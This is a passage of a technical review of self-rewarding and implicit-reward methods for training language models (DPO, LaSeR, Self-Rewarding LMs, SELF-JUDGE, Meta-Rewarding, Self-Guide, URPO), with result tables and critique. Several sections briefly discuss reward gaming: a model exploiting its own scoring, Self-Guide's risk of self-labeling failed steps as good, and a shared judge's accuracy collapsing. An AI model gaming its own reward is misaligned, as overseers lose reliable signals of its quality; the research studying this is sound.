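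The researchers then used two ordinary preference datasets and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another test set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
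| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Changes in wording hurt implicit rewards more than reward heads, but implicit rewards did better when models trained on chat were tested on math and code. Sensitivity to wording doesn't explain this advantage, and Razin's team leave the explanation to future work. They also trained models to answer a judge prompt with "Yes", and these models behaved like reward heads. For a merged system, this favors training the model on a judge prompt over using an implicit reward when new responses may be worded differently.

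The result applies only indirectly to the endogenous reward. Razin and colleagues' models learned their rewards from a limited set of preference pairs, whereas an endogenous reward comes from training on a huge range of text. "Yes" and "Sure" both appear in many contexts in that text, which may reduce the harm from competition between tokens. But the endogenous reward also adds up the log probabilities of exact tokens, so two responses with the same meaning can still get very different scores. Its lack of a reference model is unlikely to help, because Razin and colleagues found that the gap remained when they removed the reference model from implicit rewards.

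A newer comparison also favors explicit rewards. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models generalize across different preferences. The implicit reward from Tulu 3 8B, a DPO model, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model also based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ranked 68.0% correctly. At picking the best of several responses, they scored 31.1% and 46.6%, respectively. The two models had different training data, so this comparison, unlike Razin's experiments, doesn't isolate the effect of the reward type.

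### LaSeR: a score in the probability of one token

When reasoning is long, implicit rewards can also be biased by length. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed these rewards for 32 solutions to one competition problem and found that longer solutions tended to score higher. Incorrect solutions are often longer than correct ones, so this bias can favor wrong answers. They tested only one problem, but the cause is general because the reward is a sum over tokens.

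LaSeR instead trains the model to put its score into the probability of a single token. It uses a special token z that never appears in normal text, and reads its probability just after the solution ends:

score = β_v · log [π(z | x, y) / π₀(z | x, y)]

Here β_v is the KL coefficient for the scoring task, set to 0.1. The formula is DPO's implicit reward applied to one token, with the problem and the solution together as the prompt. This time the normalising term is close to zero and can be dropped. In the reference model, z has a probability of about e⁻²³, or one in 10 billion. Multiplying that by exp(1/β_v) = e¹⁰ for a correct solution gives e⁻¹³, still about one in 440,000, so the normalising sum stays almost exactly 1. A LaSeR score can therefore be interpreted on its own, with a target of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, whereas a DPO reward has meaning only relative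 to another response to the same prompt.

The reference probability of z hardly varies between solutions, so Yang and colleagues replace its logarithm with a constant, −23 for their Qwen models:

score = 0.1 × (log π(z | x, y) + 23)

A log probability of −13 gives a score of 1, −23 gives 0, and −18 gives 0.5, the threshold for judging a solution correct. Scoring a solution takes one additional token and no reference model. This takes much less compute than writing out a critique, but only slightly less than asking a short Yes/No question that reuses the stored keys and values.

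During GRPO training, each solution receives a verifiable reward, and the loss includes an extra term for the squared difference between the model's own score and that reward. After a warm-up period, the model's score also helps to train its writing, with 90% of the advantage coming from the verifiable reward and 10% from the self-score.

The table gives average results on mathematics tests. The verdict score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the model's correct solutions and accuracy on its incorrect ones, so a model that approves everything gets zero.

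| Starting model | Problems solved, GRPO | Problems solved, LaSeR | Verdicts, GRPO | Verdicts, LaSeR | Verdicts, separate 72B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker 3B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 45.0 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 | 76.8 |

The large gain in verdicts over GRPO is partly due to the GRPO models receiving only a judge prompt, with no training in judging. The comparison with the 72-billion-parameter reward model is more impressive, although it helped LaSeR to learn from its own model's solutions. The gains in problem solving were small. Without the self-score in the advantage, Qwen2.5 7B solved 41.1%, slightly less than with plain GRPO.

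The tiny target probabilities were important for preserving the quality of the model's writing. When the team instead trained the model to give the special token a probability near 1 after correct solutions, its rewards for problem solving fell markedly. They also considered reading the score one position earlier, where the model ends its response, which would avoid processing the additional token. But the model then sometimes wrote the special token and kept generating.

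LaSeR worked less well outside mathematics. On general reasoning questions, the verdict score during training reached only 65% to 70%, and using the self-score as part of the reward made the model worse, so the team left it out. One likely cause is that a 1.5-billion-parameter model marked the answers, which made the training labels noisy. The self-scores still improved weighted voting among several solutions.

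### What the equivalence proves

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any reward function has an implicit version that ranks responses to each prompt the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states the converse, that any policy is the best possible one for its own implicit reward, provided it never produces anything to which the reference model gives zero probability.

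Even a bad policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. If developers trained a model with DPO on pairs whose labels were swapped, the model would be optimal for a reward that favors the worse responses. Every policy can be read as a reward function, but whether that reward ranks new responses well depends on the training data and on how the network generalises.

It also limits what a model can gain from its own implicit reward. With the same reference model and the same β, reinforcement learning on that reward reproduces the policy that defined it. If developers use the trained model as the new reference, the best policy exaggerates the changes from the first round. In the DPO example, the gap between the two responses' gains in log probability would grow from 7 to 14, with no new evidence about which response is better.

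## Self-Rewarding Language Models: training on one's own scores

Training a model on its own implicit reward adds no new evidence. But prompting the same network to judge responses gives it a different task, and the resulting scores can contradict the policy's preferences. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used such scores as the training signal in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They wanted to replace the frozen reward model, whose quality depends on a fixed set of human labels, with a judge that could improve as the model got better at generating responses.

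### How a round works

Yuan's team fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations with ranked responses. The first set had 3,200 requests with good responses. The second had 1,630 examples of judging a response, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. Open Assistant contains rankings but no justifications or scores, so the team generated these with a model trained only on the first set and kept those whose scores agreed with the human rankings. They called the model trained on both sets M₁.

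To begin the next round, a fixed chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new requests. M₁ wrote four responses to each request and scored each response three times, using a judge prompt with an additive five-point scale. A response earns one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the request, and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organized, and in the style of an AI assistant, and a fifth for expert quality.

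Suppose the four responses score (4, 4, 3), (5, 4, 5), (3, 3, 4) and (4, 4, 4), for averages of 3.67, 4.67, 3.33 and 4.00. The second response becomes the chosen one in a preference pair, and the third becomes the rejected one. If the highest and lowest averages are equal, software discards the request. M₁ produced 3,964 pairs this way, and training it on them with DPO produced M₂. M₂ then produced 6,942 pairs for training M₃.

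The results depended on the scoring prompt, the judging examples and the low-scoring responses. A model without judging practice ranked 65.1% of pairs as people had when given the additive prompt, but only 26.6% with an alternative prompt that described each score as a separate category. When the team left out the judging examples, most scores were 4, and the first round produced only 541 usable pairs. Fine-tuning on 11,254 responses with perfect scores, without any rejected ones, brought no improvement over the model trained on the first set alone.

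### Results after each round

| Measure | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, math, code and reasoning only | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

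With GPT-4 as judge, M₂ beat M₁ in 55.5% of direct comparisons and lost in 11.7%, while M₃ beat M₂ in 47.7% and lost in 12.5%. M₃ also had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than Claude 2 and Gemini Pro. Those models were current in January 2024 but are now obsolete, so the figures are useful only for comparing one training round with the next.

GPT-4 rated the later writing clearly higher, but the responses also more than doubled in length, and language models used as judges tend to favor long responses. Yuan and colleagues' own blind ratings of responses to 50 requests showed the same trend. Performance in mathematics hardly improved, and they suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

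Most of the improvement in judging came from training on human rankings, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-scoring took place. The two self-scored rounds added 3.0 points, and part of that gain may be chance because the test set had only 541 responses. The researchers think judging improved because it is a form of instruction following.

Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran only three iterations in one setting, counting the initial fine-tuning as the first, and expected the gains to level off eventually. They did no safety evaluation, and they left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring.

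### The generation–verification gap

Self-scoring can help if a model recognizes a good response more reliably than it produces one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's responses, and let f_w be the same model's output after its own scores have filtered or reweighted it. The generation–verification gap is

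gap(f) = J(f_w) − J(f)

For responses that are either right or wrong, suppose a share p of the responses to a question is right. The model approves a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. Keeping only approved responses gives

gap = a·p / [a·p + b·(1 − p)] − p

With p = 0.4, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, 57% of the approved responses are right, so the gap is 17 percentage points. The gap is positive only if a is larger than b. A model that approves 90% of right responses and 90% of wrong ones has a gap of zero, no matter how confident its verdicts are.

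Training then has to teach the model to write like its filtered output. One round improves the model by at least the gap minus whatever the training fails to transfer.

Song's team measured the gap for Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been instruction-tuned. On mathematics, small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B showed no positive gap with nearly every judging method, although they solved some of the problems. For larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute, at least when the model explained its verdict before giving a score.

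The type of task mattered too. On factual questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. Recognizing the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, the gap was large, but only for the largest models. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it approved were correct. The 7-billion-parameter version had no gap, even though checking a sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in.

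#### Why the improvement stops

If a and b stayed the same in the example above, accuracy would rise from 40% to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. In Song's experiments with Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K, the gap instead fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

One reason is that errors get harder to spot as the writer improves. In experiments that paired different models as writer and judge, the gap was larger with stronger judges and smaller with stronger writers. A self-scoring model therefore has to become a better judge as its writing improves, or the gap will shrink.

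Self-training can also reduce the variety of a model's responses. After self-training, the models were more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. If a model rejects a rare correct answer, training makes that answer rarer. Once all its responses to a question contain the same mistake, there is no better one to select. Training on a model's own output without a reliable check can also make quality collapse more broadly.

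Some of the apparent improvement in such experiments does not come from judging. After one round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than even their filtered responses had. Song and colleagues traced this to fine-tuning, which had taught the models the answer format the test required. Better judging can still extend the gains. For Qwen-2 72B, three judging methods produced gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately, and 3.7 points when a response had to pass all three.

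### Sharpening: using what the model already contains

A model can't gain new information about the world by training on its own output, so it may seem odd that self-training works at all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, answer that it saves computation. A model may contain a good response that is hard to find by generating text, and training can make that response easy to produce. They call this sharpening, which means shifting a model toward the responses that its own reward rates highest:

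π_new(x) ≈ the response y with the highest r_self(x, y)

Their theory uses the simplest self-reward, the log probability of the response. Suppose a model starts a response with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, the most likely continuation has probability 0.4, and after B, 0.9. The most likely response starting with A then has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the most likely one starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Picking the most likely token at each step therefore chooses A and misses the most likely response. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely of all possible responses can be intractable.

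Whether sampling can find it depends on a quantity called coverage:

C = E[1 / π(y* | x)]

Here y* is the likeliest response to prompt x. If y* has a probability of one in 1,000 for every prompt, C is 1,000. Huang's team proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Fine-tuning on the likeliest of many samples comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C, but only under further assumptions about the model.

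For every combination of model and task tested, choosing the likeliest of 50 responses gave better results than drawing one at random. Drawing more samples sometimes made results worse, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because the likeliest responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Fine-tuning on the selected responses raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K, relative to the original model picking its likeliest token at each step. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each training run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

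*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) extends the analysis to repeated rounds, in which the reward is the log probability under the latest model. If β is 1 and each update reaches its target exactly, every round squares the probabilities, as training on the undiscounted endogenous reward does. Over three rounds, a response that starts out twice as likely as another becomes 256 times as likely. This would explain the fast gains and the fast loss of variety. But Yuan's model used written scores, whose errors may differ from those of its probabilities, so these theorems don't establish that Yuan's method works.

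### SELF-JUDGE: learning to judge first

Shortly after Yuan's paper, *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar system called SELF-JUDGE. Its judge needs less compute because it compares two responses and answers with a single token, A or B. Lee's team trained Llama 2 7B on a mixture of good responses and such comparisons, all from existing preference data. They then made two copies of the model. One copy wrote pairs of responses. The other stayed frozen, picked the better response in each pair, and served as DPO's reference model. To reduce position bias, they gave the judge each pair in both orders.

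Yuan's team generated thousands of pairs before each update, so most of them came from a slightly outdated model. SELF-JUDGE compares responses from the current policy throughout training. The table shows win rates against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, after training on two different preference datasets:

| Method | Human labels (HH-Helpful) | GPT-4 labels (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good responses only | 24.8% | 69.0% |
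| PPO with a separate reward model | 33.5% | 71.7% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 35.1% | 80.3% |
| SELF-JUDGE | 44.9% | 80.8% |

SELF-JUDGE did much better than the alternatives on the first dataset. On the second, it clearly beat PPO but did about as well as ordinary DPO, which needs no judge.

Learning to write made the model a slightly better judge. On held-out pairs from HH-Helpful, a separate reward model was right 66.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a model trained only to compare responses and 68.3% for one also trained to write them. With 13 billion parameters, joint training raised accuracy more, from 66.9% to 72.1%. Adding explanations and specific principles such as honesty to the training examples raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 80.5% to 84.0%, but made the model's initial writing slightly worse.

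The finished model could also hold a knockout tournament among 16 of its own responses and return the winner. This raised the win rate of the version trained with explanations from 80.0% to 88.4%.

Lee's team also tested a judge that changes during training. Using the current policy as judge worked, but slightly less well than using the frozen copy, with a win rate of 42.4% on the first dataset compared with 44.9%. The method needs preference data at the start. Lee and colleagues note that they did not focus on safety.

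### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgments

The rounds in which Yuan's model scored its own responses trained it only to write better responses, and any improvement in its judging was a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that this is why such training soon stops producing gains. It adds a third task, alongside writing and judging, in which the model compares its own judgments.

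The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan's judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 requests and judged every response 11 times. For each request, software picked the response whose scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The model was then prompted to compare the judgments of that response in pairs and choose the one that applied the scoring rules more accurately. The best and worst judgments formed a preference pair, which trained the model to judge. The first two rounds used pairs of both responses and judgments, and the last two used only pairs of responses.

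The method also limits response length by choosing the shortest response whose score is close to the top, rather than always the top-scoring one. Suppose the scores range from 2.5 to 4.5 and the tolerance is 10% of that range. The chosen response is then the shortest with at least 4.3 points, and the rejected response is the longest with at most 2.7.

The table compares Meta-Rewarding with Yuan's method under the same length rule. It gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

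| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Responses stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout, so length can't explain these gains. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the win rate rose from 20.6% for the original Llama model to 29.1%. The evidence for the additional judging step is weaker. After three rounds, the two methods were only 0.6 points apart, and most of the final difference appeared in the fourth round, two rounds after the judging practice had ended. A better judge could produce this delayed benefit, but so could chance, since the comparison comes from a single run on 805 requests.

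### Self-Guide: scoring each step of an agent's work

These methods score whole responses, which is a problem when success depends on many intermediate steps. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents, which take a series of actions in an environment and often learn only at the end whether they succeeded.

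In their method, Self-Guide, the model reviews its progress before each action. It writes a one-line reason and labels the latest step positive, neutral or negative. It then reads this assessment when choosing its next action. During training, the labels also become rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1:

R = R_env + λ · (sum of the label rewards)

R_env is the environment's own reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and λ sets the weight of the labels. Even if every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the labels can give a higher score to one that got closer to the goal.

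This is risky because the same network writes the labels and receives the reward. With λ at 1 in this formula, a model that labeled every step of a failed 50-step attempt as good would receive 5 points from the labels, compared with 1 point for completing the task. Wang's team therefore vary λ over the 100 training steps. It stays at 0 until step 40, so that the model first learns to give useful guidance. It rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70, and falls back toward 0 by step 80, so that training finishes on the environment's reward.

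They tested three text-based environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, science experiments in ScienceWorld and online shopping in WebShop. The table gives success rates for the smallest and largest of their three models:

| Model and environment | GRPO | With guidance | With guidance and label rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ScienceWorld | 42.6% | 49.3% | 52.1% |
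| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 32.0% | 49.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 83.6% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 64.0% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 65.6% | 76.6% | 80.5% |

Most of the improvement came from reading the guidance before acting. The label rewards added less, and their effect depended on timing. When the label rewards had full weight from the start, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop was 39.7%, compared with 49.2% for guidance alone. Keeping them at full weight until the end gave 53.2%, compared with 56.3% for the full schedule.

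The guidance improved during training. With the policy fixed at step 40, the success rate on WebShop was 18% with guidance from step 10, 25% with guidance from step 40 and 27% with guidance from step 80. Before training, guidance could replace one mistake with another. Among failed shopping attempts, it cut the share with a premature purchase from 69% to 22%, but raised the share with repeated identical searches from 18% to 68%.

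Wang and colleagues also tried preparing the guidance in advance. They used a 32-billion-parameter model, which was given the outcome of each attempt, to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model to label the steps of recorded ALFWorld attempts. The smaller model got better at labeling those recordings, but this didn't reliably help reinforcement learning. Using its labels as rewards made training unstable, and using them only as guidance brought no lasting gain. The team attributes this to the recordings no longer resembling what the agent did as it learned.

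This seems to conflict with SELF-JUDGE, where a frozen judge did slightly better than one that changed with the policy. But the frozen judge was a copy of the initial policy and compared complete responses to ordinary requests, while Self-Guide had to assess unfinished attempts at long tasks. The distillation test also covered only one environment and one small model, so it doesn't show that every judge trained in advance would fail.

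## URPO: generation and scoring trained in one reinforcement learning loop

Yuan's team used human rankings to teach their model to judge, but only at the start, so later rounds relied on what it had already learned. URPO (Unified Reward & Policy Optimization), by Lu and colleagues, trains one network to write and judge in the same batches throughout training, with GRPO as the only training algorithm. They argue that without outside preference data, a model might learn to exploit weaknesses in its own scoring instead of writing better responses.

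### Three kinds of data in each batch

Each batch contains 256 prompts, some of which are math or programming problems from a set of about 119,000. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a rule-based check identifies the correct ones.

Other prompts contain a question and several existing responses, which people or AI models have already ranked. The model writes a score for each response, and its reward depends on how well the scores match that ranking. These examples come from five public preference datasets. GPT-4 labeled one of them, UltraFeedback, so the model learns to judge partly from another model.

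The rest are open-ended instructions with no known answer, taken from a set of 180,000. The model writes eight responses to each instruction, then scores all eight from a single judge prompt. Each response's score becomes its reward.

### The ranking reward

For the ranking task, the reward is Kendall's τ, a standard measure of how well two orderings agree. If sᵢ is the model's score for response i, and gᵢ is higher the better the response's known rank, then for N responses

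τ = [2 / (N(N − 1))] · Σ sign[(sᵢ − sⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)]

where the sum covers every pair of responses. Each pair adds 1 if the model put it in the right order, −1 if it put it in the wrong order, and 0 if it gave both responses the same score. The factor in front divides by the number of pairs, so τ runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose the correct order of four responses is A, B, C, D, and the model scores them 9, 6, 7 and 2. Of the six pairs, only B and C are in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the model had given B and C the same score, τ would be 5/6 = 0.83. A tie lowers τ less than a mistake does, but a guess that is right more than half the time gives a higher τ on average than a tie. This encourages the model to distinguish between responses, which it needs to do when it later scores its own.

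The model writes eight judgments of each ranking prompt, and GRPO reinforces those with above-average rewards.

Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the scores, but when the model scores its own responses, the GRPO advantages also depend on the spacing. Scores of 9, 8, 7 and 2 have the same τ as scores of 9, 4, 3 and 2, but the first set gives advantages of +0.93, +0.56, +0.19 and −1.67, and the second gives +1.67, −0.19, −0.56 and −0.93. The second-best response therefore becomes more likely with the first set and less likely with the second, although nothing trains the model to space its scores correctly. Converting the scores to ranks before computing the advantages would remove the effect of spacing.

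### Scoring its own responses

For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on the problems and the ranking task, which gives it some practice at judging. Lu and colleagues then add the open-ended instructions and keep training on all three kinds of data, so the ranking examples can correct the model's scoring while those scores shape the policy.

On an open-ended instruction, GRPO reinforces the model's responses but not the text of its judgments, so the model is not directly rewarded for scoring generously. A uniform increase in its scores would cancel out anyway. Training the model to write responses can still change how it scores them as a side effect.

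URPO judges each group of responses once, while Yuan's method averages three judgments. The judge prompt can also be long, since eight responses of up to 4,096 tokens each can take up nearly 33,000 tokens. Because the prompt puts the responses side by side, the model can't reuse the cache it built while generating them.

Lu's team also removed the KL penalty so that the model could explore more freely. URPO therefore needs no reference model, and only one network has to stay in memory. The main limit on each update is GRPO's clipping rule, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has risen by 28% or fallen by 20% relative to the model that generated the batch.

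### Comparison with a separate reward model

The main baseline also used GRPO on problems and open-ended instructions, but a separate generative reward model scored the responses to the instructions. Lu and colleagues trained that model on the preference data, with the same judge prompt as URPO, and then froze it. The table compares the two methods on four starting models. The AlpacaEval score is a win rate judged by GPT-4o, and the math score is the average accuracy on six tests.

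| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Math, separate judge | Math, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 39.38 | 42.36 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| OctoThinker-8B, base | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

The gain on AlpacaEval is the more consistent result. A lead of 2.6 points on about 800 prompts could be due to chance, but URPO led by a similar amount or more with every starting model. Lu and colleagues don't report response lengths, so some of the lead could come from language model judges' bias toward longer text.

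The math gain was 3 points when training started from the Qwen2.5 base model but almost zero when it started from the fine-tuned version. On Qwen3, URPO did slightly worse than the baseline. Lu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had narrowed the range of solutions the model would explore. That doesn't explain the Qwen3 result, because that training also started from a base model.

Even the 3-point gain depends heavily on a few hard problems. About four-fifths of it comes from four competition tests, two from AIME and two from HMMT, with 30 problems each. Each model made eight attempts at every problem, and URPO got 107 of its 960 attempts right, compared with 73 for the baseline. The paper's headline 36% relative improvement on AIME is a rise from 12.08% to 16.46%.

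Lu's team first tried plain Llama 3.1 8B, but training became unstable and the model's performance collapsed. They switched to OctoThinker, a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training on reasoning data, and concluded that a base model needs some initial competence before intensive reinforcement learning can work. Other researchers have had similar trouble with reinforcement learning on Llama, so the collapse may have had nothing to do with self-scoring. Lu's team doesn't report whether the baseline also collapsed.

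The baseline might also have done better with a tuned KL penalty. The paper describes one set of training settings for all its experiments, which implies that the baseline had no KL penalty either. Training against a frozen reward model needs that penalty more than URPO does, because a frozen model can't adapt as the policy changes. When a frozen scalar reward model replaced the generative one, the Qwen2.5 base model's AlpacaEval score fell from 41.61 before training to 36.40 afterward.

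### What each kind of data contributed

Lu and colleagues also trained the Qwen2.5 base model on different mixes of the three kinds of data. The table combines their writing results with their judging results, which they measured on RewardBench. The ratios are of ranking examples to checked problems to self-scored instructions, and a dash marks a score the paper doesn't report.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Math | RewardBench |
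|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| Baseline policy and its separate judge | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |
| URPO, 1:1:1 | 44.84 | 35.66 | – |
| URPO, 3:1:1 | 42.11 | 35.77 | – |
| URPO, 1:1:0 (no instructions) | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| URPO, 2:1:0 (no instructions) | – | – | 85.31 |
| URPO, 1:0:1 (no problems) | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| URPO, 0:1:1 (no rankings) | – | – | 62.39 |

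Most of the math gain did not require self-scoring. The model trained without open-ended instructions never learned from its own scores, yet it averaged 35.03 in math, 2.4 points above the baseline. Unlike the baseline policy, it had practiced ranking responses, which may have improved its reasoning, as Lu and colleagues believe. But its training was also not divided between math and open-ended instructions. A run on the checked problems alone would help separate these explanations, because if it also reached about 35, the ranking practice would have added little.

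Some of the improvement probably came from abilities that Qwen2.5 already had. The model trained without any checked problems improved from 2.08% to 12.50% on AIME, slightly above the 12.08% of the baseline, which was trained on such problems. Its accuracy on the easier GSM8K questions fell from 82.71% to 72.63%. Reinforcement learning may have made the model reason longer or finish its answers properly, which would matter more on competition problems.

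A model trained with a separate reward model can also improve at both math and open-ended requests. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained first on math with a rule-based check, then on chat with a separate reward model. It had the highest math scores of the study's reinforcement learning runs at that size and scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, where models trained only with the rule-based check scored at most 35.1. Improvement in both areas is therefore not in itself evidence for merging the two models.

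### Is the merged model a better judge?

In their abstract, Lu and colleagues attribute an AlpacaEval score of 44.84 and a RewardBench score of 85.15 to the same unified model. Their tables show that the scores come from two models trained on different mixes of data. The model that scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval was trained on its own scores, and the paper reports no RewardBench result for it. Open-ended instructions were left out of the training data for the other model, which scored 31.43 on AlpacaEval, ten points lower than the base model before URPO training.

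The later version, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, doesn't resolve this. Lu and colleagues still pair the two scores in the abstract, and the table of judging results still has no row for the 1:1:1 mix.

The best evidence about a model that both generates and scores responses comes from the one trained on the mix without checked problems. It trained on its own scores and still reached 84.70 on RewardBench and 43.11 on AlpacaEval, slightly ahead of the baseline on both, so self-scoring evidently didn't ruin its judgment. The 1:1:1 model may well have scored about the same, but no one has measured it.

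The comparison with the separate judge also does not separate the effect of merging from the effect of the data. The separate judge trained only on preference data, while the model that scored 85.15 also trained on math and programming. Lu and colleagues credit the extra data for the difference and suggest that the same data could improve a standalone reward model. If they are right, the result supports training judges on reasoning problems, whether or not they share weights with the policy.

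Even that explanation fits the detailed scores poorly:

| RewardBench category | Separate judge | URPO, 1:1:0 | URPO, 1:0:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.65 | 94.69 | 93.16 |
| Chat Hard | 63.82 | 73.68 | 71.71 |
| Safety | 86.89 | 87.36 | 88.65 |
| Reasoning | 86.84 | 84.88 | 85.30 |

The model trained on reasoning problems was worse at judging reasoning than the separate judge. Its whole advantage over that judge came from Chat Hard, a set of pairs in which the worse response is deceptively good. The model trained without checked problems had nearly the same advantage on Chat Hard, and so did the team's scalar reward model, which scored 72.81. The separate generative judge may have been unusually weak on this category.

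The evidence for preference data is much stronger. Without it, the RewardBench score was 62.39, only five points above the untrained model and more than 20 points below every URPO mix that included it. Training on checked problems and on its own scores did not teach the model to judge well. Lu and colleagues limit this conclusion to training that starts from a base model, since an instruction-tuned model already judges fairly well: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.50 without any of this training.

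A higher RewardBench score also doesn't guarantee a better reward for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared policies trained against two versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before scoring. The policy trained against the specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained against the off-the-shelf version was rated 542. In a related experiment, the judge that was most accurate on a fixed test did not produce the best policy.

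### Isolating the effect of shared weights

URPO differs from its baseline in four ways. The policy and judge share weights, the judge keeps learning during policy training, the judge also trains on math and programming, and the policy also trains on ranking. Any of these could explain the better results.

To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers could make two copies of the model at the end of the 100-step warm-up and keep training both on the checked problems and ranking examples. One copy would also write responses to the open-ended instructions and learn from the scores given by the other, the judge. This judge would differ from URPO's only in that training on the open-ended instructions could not change it. If URPO still did better over several runs, sharing would be the likely reason.

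Freezing the second copy in a further run would show how much continued training of the judge matters. The same final models from all three systems would need to be tested on AlpacaEval, math and RewardBench. Ideally, they would also be tested on ranking responses from late in training, since the judge has to score those.

Other papers cover parts of this comparison. *Cooper* (2025) updates a policy and a separate reward model in the same training step, but its reward model takes a reference answer as input, which open-ended instructions don't have. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that freezing the verifier, rather than updating it along with the generator, lowered performance on all five of its benchmarks. This supports Lu and colleagues' objection to a static judge, but a judge can be updated without sharing the policy's weights.

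The closest match is an image generation experiment in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026), which trained a model that makes images and scores how well they fit the prompt. The scoring used the model's current weights in one condition and its original weights in the other. Both conditions trained the same set of policy weights, and each had five runs.

Sharing reduced the judge's chance of scoring a good image above a bad one from 81% to 63% on a fixed set of images. The frozen judge's accuracy stayed the same by design, but performance on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, still fell by 7.6 points with it, compared with 9.4 points with the shared judge. The correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of outside image scorers also fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. In another run, Chen and Pan let the judge change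 with the policy for 250 steps and then froze it. This removed 89% of the effect of sharing, but image quality still fell.

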